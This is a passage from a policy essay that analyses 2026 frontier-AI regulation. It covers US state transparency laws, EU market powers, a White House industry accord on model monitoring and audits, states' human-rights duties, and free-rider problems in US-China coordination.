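| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols and answer to a new state office | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Publish a safety framework, have independent audits and run an anonymous reporting process | None |

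The laws assign duties based on the computing power used to train a model. California's duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company may train a model with a hundred times the threshold computing power as long as it completes the required paperwork. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company under the strictest rules. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

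Europe comes closest to limiting risky scaling. The European Commission can remove a dangerous model from the European market. This power affects release, not training, but a company has less reason to train a model that it can't sell. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves, within the code's guidance.

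California nearly had a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several later state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

Supporters of the newer laws see an advantage in starting with transparency requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) argues that legislators risk entrenching bad policies if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

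This is a reasonable defence if the dangers give some warning first. But disclosure doesn't solve a collective action problem. If each company is scaling because the others are, publishing their safety plans will confirm that everyone is scaling. A company can also comply with a framework that commits it to very little. The audits in Illinois may be more useful, because developers that want to slow down need trustworthy evidence about their rivals. They could also have effects far beyond Illinois, since many developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

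The federal government has resisted state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them, but they remain enforceable unless a court rules otherwise, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*. A bipartisan draft bill would have overridden state AI laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. One national standard could be better than several state ones, but only if Congress enacted federal rules to replace the state laws it overrode.

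### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though its measures could later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

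Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a public signature makes it easier to blame a company that later dismisses its auditor. But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so outsiders will find it hard to compare the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't ask anyone to slow down, so a company could keep every promise in it while scaling as fast as it liked.

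### Who may enforce restraint, and on whom

Skjerve and Lavik's definition refers to the community a person belongs to. For an AI developer, that could be the profession, a state or humanity.

The AI engineering profession understands the work best, but it has little formal power over its members. A medical board can stop a doctor from practising by taking away their licence, but AI engineers don't need a licence to work. A state can fine a company or close a data centre, but only within its jurisdiction, and the risk falls on humanity as a whole, which has no shared legislature.

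Anyone whom a developer puts in serious danger can fairly demand that it stop, so a farmer in Indonesia has as much right to object as a voter in California. Forcing the developer to stop also requires legitimate authority over it, which for most frontier developers belongs to the government of the United States or China. When one of these governments restrains a developer, it also protects many people who never had a vote. Their safety gives it more reason to act, though it has less political incentive to protect them.

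Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI through regulation. They base this duty on the right to life in human rights law and on the precautionary principle, which they consider part of general international law. The principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious and irreversible harm. If they are right, a government that leaves AI developers unregulated violates its own legal duty.

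The part about the right to life has good support. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private companies. The precautionary principle has weaker support. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong versions of it forbid every option, because inaction has risks too. For example, a government could argue that slowing AI development might lead to deaths by delaying medicines.

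Enforcement is also a problem. China has signed the treaty but never ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but declared that people can't rely on the treaty's rights directly in American courts. Even a state that accepted the duty might think audits and incident reports were enough to meet it.

States can regulate outside companies that do business in their markets. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, so it can cover a foreign company that does business there but not a developer that stays away. Juvshik argues that countries face the same limit, since China and Japan could free ride if the United States regulated AI research. He compares this to the Paris Agreement on climate change, which the United Nations has no power to enforce.

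Free riders abroad weaken the case for a national limit but don't necessarily defeat it. In the earlier example, the American limit still lowered the total risk unless Chinese developers doubled their share. American companies could fairly complain that they carried a burden their competitors escaped. This unfairness is a reason to start with a modest limit, work hard to get other countries to join, and tighten the limit as they do. It would justify having no limit only if foreign developers were likely to add back most of the risk the limit removed.

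In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

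The warning channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but each side would learn of a failure only after it had happened. To agree on a limit, each government would need to know what the other's companies were about to train, and the plans Bessent described would not provide that information.
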